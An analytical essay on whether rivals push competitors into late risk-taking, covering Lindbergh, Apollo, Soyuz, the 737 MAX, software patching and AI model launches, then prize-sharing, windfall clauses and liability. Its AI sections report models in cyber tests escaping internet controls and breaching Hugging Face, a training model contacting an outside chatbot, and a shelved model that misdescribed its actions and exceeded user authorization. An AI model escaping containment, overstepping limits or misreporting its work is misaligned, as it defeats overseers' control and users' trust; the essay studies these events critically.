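Lindbergh did have to decide late when to leave. When he reached New York on May 12, Byrd's and Levine's planes were already there. The rules required sixty days' notice, which he had not given, so he risked forfeiting the $25,000 prize by leaving early, though its trustees later waived the rule. Without rivals, he probably would have waited out the notice period. It's less clear that they made him fly in worse conditions, since he waited a week for the forecast to improve. Even then, his plane needed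 4,200 feet of a muddy 5,000-foot runway to take off.

The race was close from April onwards, but the least prepared takeoff was Fonck's the previous September, so risk-taking did not rise steadily as the finish neared. The cluster of deaths just before the finish also has a simpler explanation than rivalry. A long-distance plane carries its full load of fuel only in the last tests and on the flight itself, so the most dangerous step comes at the end even for a crew with no rivals.

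The selection problem is less severe in this case than in most, because historians have also studied the competitors who survived. Fourteen aviators took to the air in pursuit of the prize between April 14 and May 21, 1927, and four of them died, according to Macmillan's description of Joe Jackson's history *Atlantic Fever*.

### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

In 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing astronauts on the Moon by the end of the decade. NASA, the US space agency, planned its first crewed Apollo flight for February 1967. On January 27, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing the launch in their spacecraft when a fire started and killed all three. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure, which makes fires spread very fast. The cabin burst about 15 seconds after the first report of fire, and the hatch took at least 90 seconds to open.

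*Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), a report by the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, attributes the fire mainly to complacency. NASA had used pure oxygen safely for years in its two earlier crewed programs, Mercury and Gemini, and its engineers believed they had removed everything that could start a fire. Nobody classified the rehearsal during which the fire broke out as hazardous, so, according to *Moonport*, a history of NASA's launch site, the site's safety staff did not put in place the precautions they normally required for a hazardous test. The first firefighters took almost nine minutes to arrive.

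Engineers had considered a quick-opening hatch but accepted the slow one because they feared that a quick-opening one might open by accident in space. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* add that a quick exit helps only during tests on the ground, because a crew in space has nowhere to go.

There is some evidence of schedule pressure. James Webb, the head of NASA, told the senators that the redesign after the fire drew partly on knowledge that NASA already had but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". As an example of the improvements, he cited removing as much combustible material as possible. A review in late 1965 had also found serious problems with schedules, costs and performance at North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft. NASA officials testified that these problems had nothing to do with the fire. Senators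 Edward Brooke and Charles Percy replied that the spacecraft that burned was on the production line during the review, but they did not say that the problems caused the fire.

Three months later, the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov on Soyuz 1, the first crewed flight of a new spacecraft. In the three uncrewed tests before it, the first spacecraft destroyed itself on the way back to Earth, the second was lost when its rocket exploded on the launch pad, and the third returned with a hole in its heat shield. When one of Komarov's solar panels failed to open, mission controllers brought him home early and canceled the launch of a second crew that was supposed to dock with him. His main parachute stuck in its container, his reserve parachute did not open properly, and he died when the spacecraft hit the ground.

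Soyuz 1 is a better example than Apollo 1 of people knowingly taking a risk. Before Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961, Soviet engineers had waited for two successful uncrewed tests in a row. In 1967 they launched a cosmonaut without one fully successful test. The Soviet Union had not flown a crew for two years, during which NASA had flown ten, and Soviet leaders wanted a success in the year of the Russian Revolution's fiftieth anniversary. But the evidence for this pressure comes mostly from participants' diaries and memoirs, because the Soviet government never published a full inquiry. The program's chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had also died in 1966, and his less experienced successor might have launched too early even without a rival.

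The United States and the Soviet Union saw each other as serious rivals, but the finish, a Moon landing, was still more than two years away. But the first crewed flight of a new spacecraft was near. The Apollo fire doesn't show a late rise in deliberate risk-taking, because NASA was following a practice that had worked before and did not recognize the danger.

### A long halt and a sudden jump

After the fire, NASA did not fly a crew until October 1968, 20 months later than planned. It restricted combustible material in the cabin, developed a quick-opening hatch and set up a safety office separate from the people running the flights. The expected first flight slipped from March 1968 to May and then to later in the year, as the redesign was a bigger job than NASA had thought. The estimated cost of Apollo rose by $472 million, largely because of the longer schedule.

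NASA therefore became more careful as its deadline approached, contrary to the common expectation. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences supported the delay and wanted safety to come before target dates, but it defended the 1969 target as essential for managing such a large program. Brooke and Percy worried that NASA would treat the target as an order, and wrote that landing in the next decade would be no disaster. The Soviet Union also stopped flying crews for 18 months after Komarov's death, so NASA lost less ground by delaying than it might have.

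NASA then took a much bolder step. Its November 1967 schedule, which the committee reprinted, set aside the third flight of the Saturn V rocket for another uncrewed test and the fourth for a crewed test in Earth orbit of the lunar module, the craft for landing on the Moon. Instead, the third Saturn V carried Frank Borman, Jim Lovell and Bill Anders around the Moon on Apollo 8 in December 1968.

The rocket had shaken violently on its second flight, in April. Two engines had shut down early and another had failed to restart in space. Engineers had found the causes but had not yet tested all their fixes in flight. Apollo 8 also flew without a lunar module, so the crew depended on a single main engine to leave lunar orbit. Sixteen months later, the crew of Apollo 13 survived an explosion only because they could shelter in their lunar module.

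NASA knew that the Soviet Union might send people around the Moon first. In April 1968, US intelligence judged an attempt unlikely before the second half of the year and more likely in 1969. In September an uncrewed Soviet spacecraft, Zond 5, flew around the Moon and returned to Earth.

NASA also had good technical reasons for the change. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft program, proposed the flight in August, a month before Zond 5. The lunar module was behind schedule, and waiting for it would have left a crew and a rocket idle for months. In the meantime, a flight around the Moon could test navigation, communications and the higher-speed return to Earth. NASA made its final decision only after Apollo 7, the first crewed flight of the redesigned spacecraft, had gone well in October.

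Apollo 8 fits the common expectation that risk-taking rises as the prize nears better than anything else in the Moon race. The Soviet threat was credible, the 1969 target was about a year away, and NASA accepted a danger that its earlier plan would have avoided. But NASA took this risk by changing the order of its flights, and it kept the stricter safety rules it had adopted for the spacecraft. The influence of Soviet competition is also hard to judge, because the late lunar module and the 1969 target might have been enough to persuade NASA to make the change.

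The Soviet Union, which was behind in the race to land, could have gambled on flying a crew around the Moon first. In November another uncrewed spacecraft, Zond 6, lost cabin air and crashed on its return, and Soviet leaders did not send a crew. Most people remember Apollo 8 as bold because it succeeded. Had it ended as badly as Zond 6, a Senate committee would presumably have examined the memos about the Soviet threat.

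### The 737 MAX and the A320neo

In December 2010 the European aircraft maker Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Its American rival, Boeing, was slow to respond. In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner division told staff that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737, and that a completely new plane late in the decade was probably a better answer.

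*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, reports that pressure from American Airlines led Boeing to change its plans. The airline had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, but in the spring of 2011 its chief executive warned Boeing that he was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. By August, Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, a 737 with new engines. An industry analyst estimated that adding new engines would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new plane.

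Boeing was the follower, but unlike followers who gamble in a winner-take-all race, it chose the more familiar method. Coming second in the airliner market still pays well, and airlines had ordered about 5,000 MAX planes by 2018. The danger came from how Boeing carried out this cheaper plan.

The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor, although the plane had two. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

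The committee's findings include several decisions that Boeing made before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certified the plane in March 2017:

| Date | What Boeing did | Time before certification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Cut 2,000 hours from repeat tests of the plane's electronics to save money | Nearly 5 years |
| 2013 | Rejected a computerized check on airspeed readings because of its cost and the risk that pilots would need simulator training | About 4 years |
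| June 2013 | Planned to describe MCAS as part of an older system, to avoid more certification work and training | 3 years 9 months |
| December 2015 | Kept MCAS on one sensor after an employee asked whether this made it vulnerable | 1 year 3 months |
| March 2016 | Made MCAS more powerful and, hours later, asked the FAA for permission to leave it out of the pilots' manual | 1 year |

Three of these decisions came years before the finish. They followed from Boeing's early goals of keeping costs down and letting pilots of older 737s switch to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing also learned in 2012 that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidelines are based on pilots responding within four seconds. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the delay, though the rules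 did not require it to.

The decisions of March 2016 are a better example of a late rise in risk. Boeing had started flight tests in January and had to change how the plane behaved near a stall to meet the FAA's requirements. The FAA officials who agreed to remove MCAS from the manual did not know that Boeing had just made it more powerful. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the change to MCAS with its removal from the manual. A late fix like this can be dangerous even without a rival, because regulators may still be relying on what they know of the earlier version.

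Managers also kept clocks in a conference room counting down to the plane's first power-up and first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the program, called them an "excitement generator" and told investigators that he wanted staff to be thorough as well as punctual. Congressman Rick Larsen, quoted in WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane crashes*, thought the clocks signaled to employees that schedules mattered more than safety. In a November 2016 survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who checked the plane on the FAA's behalf reported undue pressure. Without a similar survey from earlier in the program, we can't tell whether the pressure was rising.

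Some of the best-known warnings came after the race to certify the plane was over. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, wrote to the head of the 737 program about exhausted workers and defects, and said he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing plane. The factory was trying to keep up with orders, and dozens of unfinished planes stood outside waiting for parts. Boeing later replied that no accident investigation had found that factory conditions contributed to the crashes.

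Boeing also maintained that it had followed the FAA's rules when certifying the plane. FAA reviewers reached the same conclusion in a draft from February 2019. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors and stopped it from activating repeatedly. The company also recommended the simulator training it had spent years trying to avoid. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

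Fear of Airbus shaped the launch of the MAX. Airbus's A320neo stayed ahead, entering service in early 2016, more than a year before the MAX. But Boeing's problems went beyond this race. Former employees told the committee that financial priorities had gradually displaced engineering ones after Boeing merged with another aircraft maker, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. Federal investigators had also found mistaken safety assumptions and weak FAA oversight behind battery fires on the 787, a larger Boeing airliner that regulators grounded in 2013. Similar failures might have occurred on the MAX even without competition from Airbus.

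It is hard to know whether Boeing's countdown clocks and cuts to testing were unusual for the industry. A comparison with Airbus would help, because it was in the same race with a similar project. House investigators collected about 600,000 pages of records on the MAX from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, but nobody has made a comparable search of the A320neo's records.

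## Software and AI model launches

Boeing corrected MCAS by changing its software, which is far easier than redesigning a wing. Software firms routinely correct their products after release with patches, and a firm that expects to do this has less reason to finish testing before launch.

### Why cheap repairs bring releases forward

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a firm that chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. The repair costs about the same with a thousand customers as with a million, because once the firm has written a patch, sending it to one more customer costs almost nothing.

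In a hypothetical example, a firm finds a bug just before launch. Fixing it before release would delay the launch by a month and cost $10 in lost profit per customer. Fixing it afterwards would require a patch costing $300,000. If a physical product had a similar defect, its maker would have to recall every unit, at $50 each.

| Customers | Cost of a month's delay | Cost of a software patch | Cost of a recall |
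| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | $0.1 million | $0.3 million | $0.5 million |
| 1,000,000 | $10 million | $0.3 million | $50 million |

With 10,000 customers, both firms should fix the defect before launching. With a million, the software firm should launch now and patch later, while the other firm should still wait. These answers would be the same even if the defect also cost the software firm $4 per customer in refunds before the patch arrived.

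In the model of Bobtcheff and colleagues, a firm cannot improve a product after releasing it. A firm that can patch its software later loses less by skipping the last tests, so the same threat from a rival should make it release even sooner.

An early, buggy release isn't necessarily bad for society. In a model by Arora and his co-authors, a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. When two firms compete, the one whose product is worth more to customers releases it earlier than a monopolist would. The product has more bugs at first, but customers can use it sooner, and the firm spends more on patches, so its quality ends up better than under a monopoly.

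Many firms now run their software on their own computers and let customers use it over the internet. *Patching the Cloud* finds that such a firm, despite bearing more of the cost of any defect, may release software earlier and with more defects than a firm whose customers run the software themselves.

### Do rivals speed up repairs?

Security flaws are the easiest defects to study because public records often show when a flaw was reported and when the firm patched it. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that publishing an unpatched flaw makes the firm nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. If a firm's daily chance of releasing a patch were 1% before publication, its chance of doing so within a month would rise from about 26% to about 53%.

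In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied flaws that several firms' products shared. Firms patched faster when a rival had the same flaw, and also when a firm in a different market had it. Competition for customers can't explain the second effect. A more likely reason is that the first patch released shows attackers where the flaw is, which leaves the other firms' customers exposed. Firms that seem to be patching faster because of rivals may therefore be doing so partly because they fear attacks.

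Web browsers don't follow the pattern. Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, studied ten years of browser patches and found that vendors responded faster when the market was more concentrated, though the effect was weaker when one vendor was very dominant. Browsers are free and earn money from advertising, so a vendor with more users has more income to protect with each patch. That might explain the result. It also means that the effect of competition on patching depends on how firms make their money.

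There is less evidence about quality at launch. In 2011 Mozilla switched from releasing a major version of its Firefox browser roughly once a year to releasing one every six weeks, a schedule its rival Chrome had already adopted. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared versions from before and after the switch. Users did not meet significantly more bugs after the change, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster, but Firefox crashed sooner after people started using it. Each new version also contained fewer changes, so we can't infer from this what happens when a firm rushes out a large release to beat a rival.

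Patches also work only if people install them. *The Attack of the Clones* tracked 1,593 flaws in ten popular Windows programs on 8.4 million computers. By the time attackers could exploit a flaw, typically no more than 14% of the vulnerable computers had the patch. In March 2017 Microsoft patched a serious Windows flaw. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to hit more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries.

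### Shorter tests for AI models

Most of the best-known AI models run on their makers' computers, so the makers can replace or withdraw them quickly. Before a launch, companies test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it does things users didn't ask for.

In May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests into one week and that members of the safety team had felt pressured to meet the launch date. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

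The Financial Times published a similar report in April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released its o3 model. It reported that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) repeats this claim and also reports an allegation that OpenAI ran many tests on earlier versions of its models than the ones it released. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety. Google had released a strong competitor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, three weeks before o3.

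In both cases a rival was close and testing time had fallen, as the preemption models predict. But by 2025 at least one large AI company released a model almost every month, so nearly every launch was close to a rival's. To show that rivals caused the haste, researchers would need launches that weren't close to a rival's, and there were hardly any.

A shorter test can also be just as thorough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, calls for automated tests that can keep up with more frequent releases, and requires them for every model it covers. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials with outside experts, happen periodically or when an internal safety group asks for them. This arrangement would reduce testing time even if OpenAI had no competitors, though competition may be part of why the company wanted to release models so often.

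The slower studies exist partly to check whether the automated tests can be trusted. To find out whether quality fell, someone would have to run the same full set of tests on AI models from before and after the change. Hill and Stein could make a similar comparison for proteins because one archive checks every protein model in the same way. AI companies mostly choose their own tests and change them from one model to the next.

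### Rules that depend on what rivals do

The same policy lets OpenAI weaken its own safeguard requirements if another company releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that critics objected to this. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, has a similar clause in a footnote to the October 2024 version of its safety policy.

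Under its clause, OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the rival has done this. It can then weaken its own safeguards only if it judges that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the rival.

The argument for such a clause is that safeguards do little good once a rival has made the same danger available to everyone. Whether this is true depends on the danger. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 10% chance of a disaster. If the disaster would come from criminals who could use either company's model equally well, removing OpenAI's safeguards leaves the risk at 10%. But if it would come from a model acting on its own, a second unprotected model with an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster raises the total risk to 19%. Safeguards that cut the second model's risk to 1% would keep the total at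 about 11%.

So a rival's carelessness could justify a company weakening its protections against criminals, but not its protections against its own model going wrong. OpenAI's first condition should rule out weakening the latter, if the company applies it honestly.

OpenAI's last condition would prevent the undercutting that Armstrong and his co-authors describe, at least between two companies that had the same condition and measured safety the same way. If one weakened its safeguards to just above the other's, the other would still be the less careful of the two, so the condition would not allow it to weaken its own. A third company with no safeguards could still lead both to weaken theirs a lot. OpenAI also decides for itself whether its safeguards are more protective, although it promises to share information that supports its judgment.

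The clause applies after a rival has released its system, so it wouldn't explain haste by a leader close to finishing. It fits a follower better. OpenAI said in its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* that it would keep using the older policy. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising that policy by August.

### A launch that OpenAI canceled

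The breach happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI found early signs that its next major model, Astra, might have what its policy calls "Critical" cyber capability.

OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it slowed down by pausing part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and putting its largest planned training run on hold. It also introduced monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and it reported that stricter security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

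On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra later that month with extra safeguards. In its 2025 policy, OpenAI had said that it expected to update its rules before any model reached that level. In mid-August, with Astra already in training, the company was still updating them. Rules can also fall behind at a company with no rivals if its technology improves faster than it expected.

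OpenAI had planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not release the new model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse on two kinds of test, sometimes describing its own actions inaccurately and sometimes going beyond what the user had authorized without asking.

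Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day, according to *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. There is no sign that OpenAI had cut its tests short, since the tests stopped the release. This is the clearest case here of a company holding back despite close competition.

It is less clear that safety outweighed competition. When OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and had released two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The company lost much less by canceling one version than it would have by losing a winner-take-all race. Customers would also have noticed a model that used their accounts without permission. Because the defect was bad for business as well as dangerous, it tested the company's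 restraint less than a harder-to-notice defect would have.

Politics may have mattered too. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, when the industry was under pressure to answer for misuse of its models. In June the government had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access one customer at a time, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. Even so, Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thinks OpenAI probably made the September decision on its own. He credits the company for that but doesn't think such decisions should be left to a company.

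In November OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The reports from 2024 and 2025 describe the opposite. Competition had continued, and the most obvious change was the breach. NASA also became more careful after the Apollo fire, although it was closer to its goal than before, so an accident can outweigh the effect of nearing the goal.

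### Why a launch is not the end of a race

Successive AI releases do not closely resemble a race with one prize, because a company that launches second still finds customers and can take the lead with its next model. By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195*.

A hypothetical company has sales of $100 million a month. Testing its next model properly would delay the launch by two months, during which it would lose 10% of its sales, or $20 million. Skipping the tests carries a 5% chance of an accident that would cost it a year's sales, which is an expected loss of $60 million, so the company should test.

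Suppose instead that the first company to launch takes a single prize of $1.2 billion, and that a two-month delay for testing cuts one company's chance of winning from 75% to 25%. Testing now costs that company $600 million on average, so it should skip the tests unless an accident would cost it more than $12 billion. An accident is no more likely than before, but the company loses far more by waiting.

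People who work on AI may nevertheless believe that a single prize exists. If one company's AI could do AI research without human help, that company might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up. OpenAI's 2025 policy treats the ability to do such research as another Critical capability. One sign of it would be an AI that, for several months, produced each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

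A company in that race could win without launching anything, because it would gain its advantage by using the model internally. If it cut corners near the finish, it would do so by training and using its models less carefully. Launch dates and the length of pre-release tests, which journalists have mostly been limited to reporting on, might look normal.

### When a patch comes too late

A company that runs a model on its own computers can usually correct rude or inaccurate answers within days. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it can't correct the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can keep using the old version, and some may do so because they want the defect.

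Keeping the weights private doesn't undo harm already done. OpenAI's policy focuses on dangers whose harm would be immediate, or that nobody could feasibly stop once they had begun. A model with Astra's abilities can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them. If a criminal had already used it to find such flaws, they would still know about them after the model was withdrawn, and the owners of the affected systems would have to write and install patches.

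AI models can also cause harm before they are launched. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's new safeguards. On September 20, another model in training found a gap in its restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted the training and testing of its most capable models until October 1.

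The company now says it can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That would limit the damage from a similar incident, provided someone notices it and gives the order.

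## Which interventions reduce late risk-taking

Being able to stop an AI model within 35 seconds limits the damage after something goes wrong. Prize-givers, regulators and competitors can also try to remove the reasons for taking the risk by changing the prize, the finish line, the consequences of an accident, what rivals know about each other, or the number of rivals and their speed. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from theoretical models, which are better for predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

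### Paying the runner-up

A second prize narrows the gap between winning and losing, so a firm gains less by skipping tests in order to win. In the earlier example of a product that improves with time, a second prize of 0.2 raised the quality of released work from 0.33 to 0.47. The effect on followers is less obvious, because a second prize also rewards them for staying in a race they would otherwise leave.

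Liu works out how a prize-giver with a fixed budget should divide it between the winner and the loser, in a version of the model where the follower can also make the discovery. The answer is the same whether the prize-giver wants the discovery as soon as possible or wants the follower to stay as long as possible. If half the budget would not cover a firm's running costs, the winner should get everything. Otherwise, the two prizes should be almost equal, because then the follower never quits.

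To see what a second prize does to gambling, take the earlier example in which the prize money is 100, each firm pays 10 a year, and only the leader can make the discovery, at a hazard rate of 0.5 a year. The gamble is as fast on average as the safe method. Liu's equations give these results:

| Prize for the winner | Prize for the loser | Gap at which the follower quits (years of progress) |
| --- | --- | --- |
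| 100 | 0 | 1.57 |
| 95 | 5 | 1.73 |
| 90 | 10 | 2.00 |
| 85 | 15 | 2.52 |
| 80 | 20 | Never quits |

With a second prize of 20, the follower can expect 0.5 × 20 = 10 a year for staying, which covers its costs. As long as winning pays more than losing, it will gamble rather than work steadily, because gambling is its only way to get ahead. The second prize therefore increases gambling by keeping the follower in the race. In this example, the extra research doesn't bring the discovery sooner, since only the leader can make it.

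However, a second prize may make the leader gamble less. In the version of the example where the gamble is 20% faster than the safe method, a leader more than 1.17 years ahead gambled to make the follower quit. If a second prize of 20 keeps the follower in the race forever, the leader no longer has that reason to gamble and uses the safe method throughout.

A large second prize can also stop the follower from gambling if gambling costs extra, which it doesn't in Liu's model. In the earlier example with rounds, a follower one behind in the last round had a 40% chance of drawing level by gambling, and tied firms split the prize money of 1. If the gamble costs an extra 0.05, the follower stops gambling once the loser's share is above 37.5%. However, a large second prize leaves less reward for winning, and Judd and colleagues point out that a smaller prize reduces all investment and delays the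 product.

Hill and Stein found that structural biologists who lose a race keep most of the credit but greatly overestimate beforehand how much they will lose. Telling them how much credit losers keep might make them more patient, so some prize-givers may not need to change the prize.

### Sharing the prize when an accident would harm everyone

In David Tan's model of two players who could each deploy AGI, the cost of a disaster drops out of the decision to deploy, because each player bears it whoever goes first. Sharing the prize works on the part that remains, the advantage of going first. Tan calculates the share S that the loser would need for players to wait until deployment was worthwhile for both of them together:

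S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D),

where π is the chance that the AGI works safely, D the cost of a disaster to each player and I the cost of deploying.

With the earlier numbers (a deployment cost of 8, an 80% chance of success and a disaster cost of 100), the loser would need 42% of the prize. Players would then wait until AGI was worth 60, whereas without sharing they deploy at 10. If the disaster cost were 1,000, the loser would need 49%. If the prize were split equally, each player would rather let the other go first, because the first player bears the deployment cost and gets no larger share. Society might then wait a long time for a safe and useful technology. Tan thinks it is better to share too much than too little, because a global disaster may cause unlimited losses, while the losses from delay are limited.

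One way to share the prize is a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. AI firms would promise in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack add this promise to the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, in which the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the firms. A pledge lowers the enmity because a rival's victory matters less if the rival will give much of the money away.

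How much it lowers the enmity depends on what firms think of the causes. Let τ be the share they pledge, and let d measure how much they dislike seeing the money donated, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Enmity then falls from e to

e(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. If d is 0.2, a pledge of 45% lowers the enmity to 0.3, and the leader can be completely safe. Its expected payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.91, even after the donation, because it no longer faces a 40% chance of disaster. The follower's expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.64. If d were 0.7, no pledge would be worthwhile for the leader.

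Firms could also sign a pledge before they know who is ahead. In the model, pledging the whole windfall at that stage removes the danger completely. The table shows when firms would agree to this, assuming an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

| Firms in the race | Disaster risk without a pledge | Firms pledge everything if d is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
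| 2 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.81 |

Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, since each has more to gain from making it safe. In a ten-firm race, they would sign even if they would rather see a competitor win than see the money donated.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm has to give up its profits while its rivals keep theirs. Making the winner pay is harder, because a firm with a transformative AI system might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it.

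They also argue that firms would rarely want to withdraw once they learned their positions. That seems too optimistic about leaders, because with two firms in the table's race, the lead is at least as large as the enmity 56% of the time. Such a leader would choose full safety even without a pledge, so the pledge only costs it money. If it broke its promise, the race would be no more dangerous, but the good causes would get nothing.

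### Moving the finish line

In Judd and colleagues' model, a patent office decides how many stages a firm must complete to receive the patent. The loser then has to stop, and the winner finishes the project alone. If the office awards the patent early, firms waste less money on duplicate work, but they rush to win the patent and the winner then slows down. If it awards the patent late, firms compete for longer.

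To show the size of this trade-off, we can add an interest rate of 10% to the earlier two-stage race for a prize of 3, so that a firm without a rival also has some reason to hurry. The winner receives the prize only when the project is complete, but after either stage the patent office can award the exclusive right to continue.

| | Patent after the first stage | Patent after the second stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
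| Effort of each firm at the start | 1.58 | 1.07 |
| Combined effort once one firm is on the last stage | 0.68 | 2.00, or 4.06 if the follower catches up |
| Average time to complete the project | 1.8 years | 1.1 years |
| Average total spending | 1.13 | 1.45 |

The early patent replaces the late sprint with an early one. It also saves money but delays the product by about nine months.

Judd and colleagues find that awarding the patent early is best when firms have similar costs. When costs differ and the patent office can't tell which firm is more efficient, a longer race helps because an inefficient firm is less likely to win it by luck. A longer race also helps if large prizes are expensive for society, for example because a patent holder charges monopoly prices. The office can then offer a smaller prize and rely on competition to keep firms working. Short races with large prizes are often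 best for society as a whole, but consumers do best with long races and smaller prizes.

Their model includes no safety tests, but corner-cutting depends on whether the race ends before or after the tests. In the earlier battery example, Ash and Birch were level with three weeks left, and skipping the last week of tests was worth $50 million to each. If the carmaker instead awarded the contract to the first firm with a working battery and had the winner run the tests afterwards, skipping them would no longer help either firm win. The winner might still skip them to save money or meet the December deadline, and both firms might rush the work that now came last before the award.

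Alternatively, the carmaker could run the tests itself and award the contract to the first battery that passed. This would be safer if its tests were good enough. It should avoid the original arrangement, in which the tests come before the finish and only the firm knows whether it has done them.

Drug patents follow the first approach, since a company can get one before its trials. A rival can't take the patent by skipping trials, but the patent term keeps running during testing, so the company still has a reason to hurry.

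### Making firms pay for unsafe releases

A penalty that falls only on the firm that causes a disaster doesn't cancel out of the decision to deploy. In Tan's model, if the deploying player must pay a liability M after a disaster, on top of the harm it suffers, players deploy once AGI is worth

(I + (1 − π)M) / π.

With the same numbers as before, a liability of 50 raises this value from 10 to 22.5, and a liability of 100 raises it to 35. A liability of 200 raises it to 60, where deployment becomes worthwhile for the two players together. This liability is twice the harm to each player because the disaster harms both.

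Tan describes this as closing the "suicide region", in which players deploy despite expecting a loss, but the players would still expect a loss. At a value of 60 and with a liability of 200, a player's expected payoff is −20 whether they deploy first or let the rival deploy. The liability delays the race until society can expect to break even, but each player still deploys out of fear of the other. Giving the loser 42% of the prize avoids this, because both players then break even at 60.

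The deterrent effect of liability is also limited by what the firm could pay after a disaster. Suppose the law sets liability at 200, but the firm would have only 15 left. The firm then behaves as if the liability were 15 and deploys once AGI is worth 13.75, and raising the legal amount would not change this. If the disaster would destroy the firm, or everyone who might sue it, liability has no effect, however large.

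Tan therefore wants firms to hand over the money before they deploy, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond (a bond whose money is forfeited if a specified event occurs). A firm would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed, and would get it back after a safe deployment.

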